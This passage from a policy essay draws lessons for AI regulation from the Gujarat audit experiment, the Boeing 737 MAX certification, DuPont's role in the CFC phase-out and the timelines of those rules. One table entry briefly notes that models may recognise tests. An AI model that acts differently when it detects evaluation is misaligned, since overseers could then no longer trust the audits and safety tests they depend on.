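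The Gujarat experiment suggests that Illinois fixed only part of the problem when it barred payment based on an AI audit's result, because developers still choose their auditors and nobody repeats the auditors' work. Outside certification under Responsible Care had no measurable effect, while the Gujarat system made a large difference by changing auditors' incentives. A state could assign auditors to developers, pay the auditors from fees that developers already owe, and have a second team repeat some of the tests.

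That would be harder to arrange for AI than for factories, because evaluators can honestly disagree about whether a model is dangerous, while engineers measuring the same chimney can expect similar numbers. Random assignment also requires many competent auditors, and few organisations can currently evaluate a frontier model. A second opinion would work best on factual questions, such as whether the developer ran a promised test or had a safeguard switched on.

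### The 737 MAX: checks by the company's own staff

The auditors in Gujarat at least worked for separate firms, whereas the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do much of the checking of designs against its safety rules. The manufacturer pays these employees, but they act on the agency's behalf. Around 1,500 people did this work at Boeing, and an FAA office with roughly 40 staff supervised them.

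The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Its new software, MCAS, could push the plane's nose down automatically based on a reading from a single sensor. In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the pilots lost control. The same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blamed the aircraft's crashes on Boeing's technical assumptions and lack of openness, and on "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, which it attributed to regulatory capture. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reported that one of the committee's main themes was "conflicted representation", meaning that Boeing employees who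 were supposed to represent the FAA also had to consider the company's interests. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had experienced undue pressure. At least four employees in this role knew that a company test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a simulated MCAS failure, a delay that could be catastrophic, and none of them told the FAA.

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification complied with FAA rules. The committee treated this as a criticism of the rules, since two planes of a compliant model had crashed in less than five months. An AI audit that checks only whether a developer followed its own framework could fail the same way.

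Democratic staff wrote the House report, and other official investigators disagreed about how much delegation was to blame. A panel appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA's delegation system was effective and that the agency had followed its process. An international review found that the FAA had not fully understood MCAS, partly because information about it reached the agency in fragments. This would explain some of the failure without regulatory capture, because officials who didn't understand the design couldn't question it.

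American airlines also had very few fatal accidents in the decade before the crashes, while the FAA was delegating much of this work. Delegation can therefore coexist with excellent safety. It seems most dangerous when a design is new, the company is in a hurry and the agency has too few experts to notice a problem, all of which are common in frontier AI.

The FAA could also ground an aircraft immediately, a power that no American AI regulator has. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, when many other countries had already done so. Regulators could be just as reluctant to issue emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act.

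The closest AI equivalent to Boeing's arrangement is a developer's internal safety team, because its members depend on the company for pay and promotion. Independent evaluators such as METR have a weaker conflict of interest. In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over which company employees could act on its behalf and protected those employees' right to contact the agency directly. AI laws could give internal safety staff a similar right and name an official for them to contact.

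### DuPont: industry support for a rule that worked

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, the world's largest producer with about a quarter of the market, argued that the science was too uncertain to justify regulation. But in 1975 it promised to stop production if credible evidence showed that CFCs were harmful.

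DuPont announced in September 1986 that it would support international limits on CFCs. A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required developed countries to halve their use by the end of the 1990s. In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month, after a panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer was already thinning, the company said it would stop making CFCs. Governments later tightened the treaty to require a full phase-out, which developed countries largely completed by 1996.

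Historians disagree about why DuPont changed its position in 1986:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific evidence persuaded the company | DuPont announced its phase-out days after the 1988 panel reported | In 1986 nobody had yet shown what caused the Antarctic ozone hole |
| DuPont expected to profit from substitutes | CFCs were cheap and earned little, while substitutes could sell for much more | The substitutes were still unproven and needed heavy investment |
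| DuPont feared a rule that covered only the United States | Environmentalists had sued the EPA to force it to regulate, and a treaty would bind European rivals too | It explains support for a treaty better than the decision to stop production |

In *There's Money in the Air* (1997), James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe emphasised DuPont's profit motive. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), doubted that DuPont had a large enough head start on substitutes to explain its decision. Fear of an American rule seems to be the best explanation for the company's change in 1986, and new science for its change in 1988. The prospect of selling substitutes probably made both changes easier to accept. DuPont could also afford to lose CFCs, which brought in only about 2% of its revenue.

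The treaty imposed real obligations whichever explanation is right, so it would have been wrong to dismiss it because DuPont supported it. DuPont cut back its research on substitutes around 1981, when regulation began to look unlikely, and expanded it again in 1986. This is good evidence that the company would not have replaced CFCs so quickly without the prospect of regulation.

AI companies' reasons for supporting a law may be just as mixed. OpenAI's support for a common framework in three states resembles DuPont's preference for rules that also bound its rivals. But DuPont could sell customers a different refrigerant that did much the same job. A frontier developer has no obvious substitute for a more capable model, so a law that restricted its best models could threaten most of its revenue. AI companies may therefore be less willing than DuPont to support strict limits, and more willing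 to support rules on documents and audits.

### How far the cases carry over

The cases are famous, have clear outcomes and left good records, so they are not a random sample. Other examples could have suggested different lessons. In 1990 California required large carmakers to make 2% of the cars they sold in the state emission-free by 1998, but it dropped that deadline in 1996 because batteries weren't good enough. Including that case would have made the Clean Air Act's success look more like luck. Philip Morris supported a 2009 law that gave the government power to regulate tobacco, and rivals complained that the law's limits on advertising would protect the company's lead. Including that case would have made industry support look more suspicious than the DuPont case does.

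Six cases therefore can't show how often strict deadlines work or how often a company's support is harmless. They can refute general claims, such as that industry support always means a weak rule or that companies are always right when they call a standard impossible. They also show how particular mechanisms fail, as the burden of proof did in the asbestos case, and lawmakers can check whether an AI bill contains the same mechanisms.

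Another limit is speed, since most of these rules took years to show results:

| Case | Time until the result was clear | How outsiders could tell | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | 11 years | Emissions reports required by federal law | No public data of this kind |
| Clean Air Act | 5 years to widespread catalytic converters | Laboratory tests of new cars | Tests that models may recognise |
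| Asbestos ban | 15 years from the act to the court decision | Court records and the absence of later bans | A count of suspension orders |
| Gujarat audits | About 2 years | A second set of readings | A second evaluator who repeats the tests |
| 737 MAX | 19 months from certification to the first crash | Crashes | Incidents that companies disclose |
| Montreal Protocol | 9 years to the end of most production in developed countries | Measurements of CFCs in the air | Estimates of computing power, which reveal little about safety |

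The EPA took ten years to get from its first notice on asbestos to a ban, which is longer than the time between OpenAI's first GPT model and 2026. A procedure that slow would be useless against a model that its developer plans to replace within months. The speed of AI development therefore makes the asbestos case more worrying and the Clean Air Act less reassuring. Congress could tolerate postponing the car limits because another year of smog, though harmful, was not irreversible. A delay of the same length in AI could cover several generations of models.

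Speed can also help a regulator, because officials who learn quickly that a rule has failed can correct it quickly, if the law allows it. Asbestos often takes decades to cause cancer, while developers disclosed some of the 2026 hacking incidents within weeks or months.

The harms in these cases were also easier to measure than the risk of an AI catastrophe. Scientists could track CFCs in the atmosphere without any company's permission. In 2018 they reported unexpected emissions of one banned CFC, which other researchers traced largely to eastern China. No instrument can detect from outside whether an AI developer has skipped a safety test. There are also no statistics on AI catastrophes, because none has happened.

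Some of the measurements existed only because legislators had required them. In 1986, after the Bhopal disaster, Congress passed a law that made American factories report their toxic emissions and gave the public access to each factory's figures. King and Lenox could not have compared members of Responsible Care with non-members without that data. The states' anonymised summaries of AI incidents won't allow that kind of comparison between developers.
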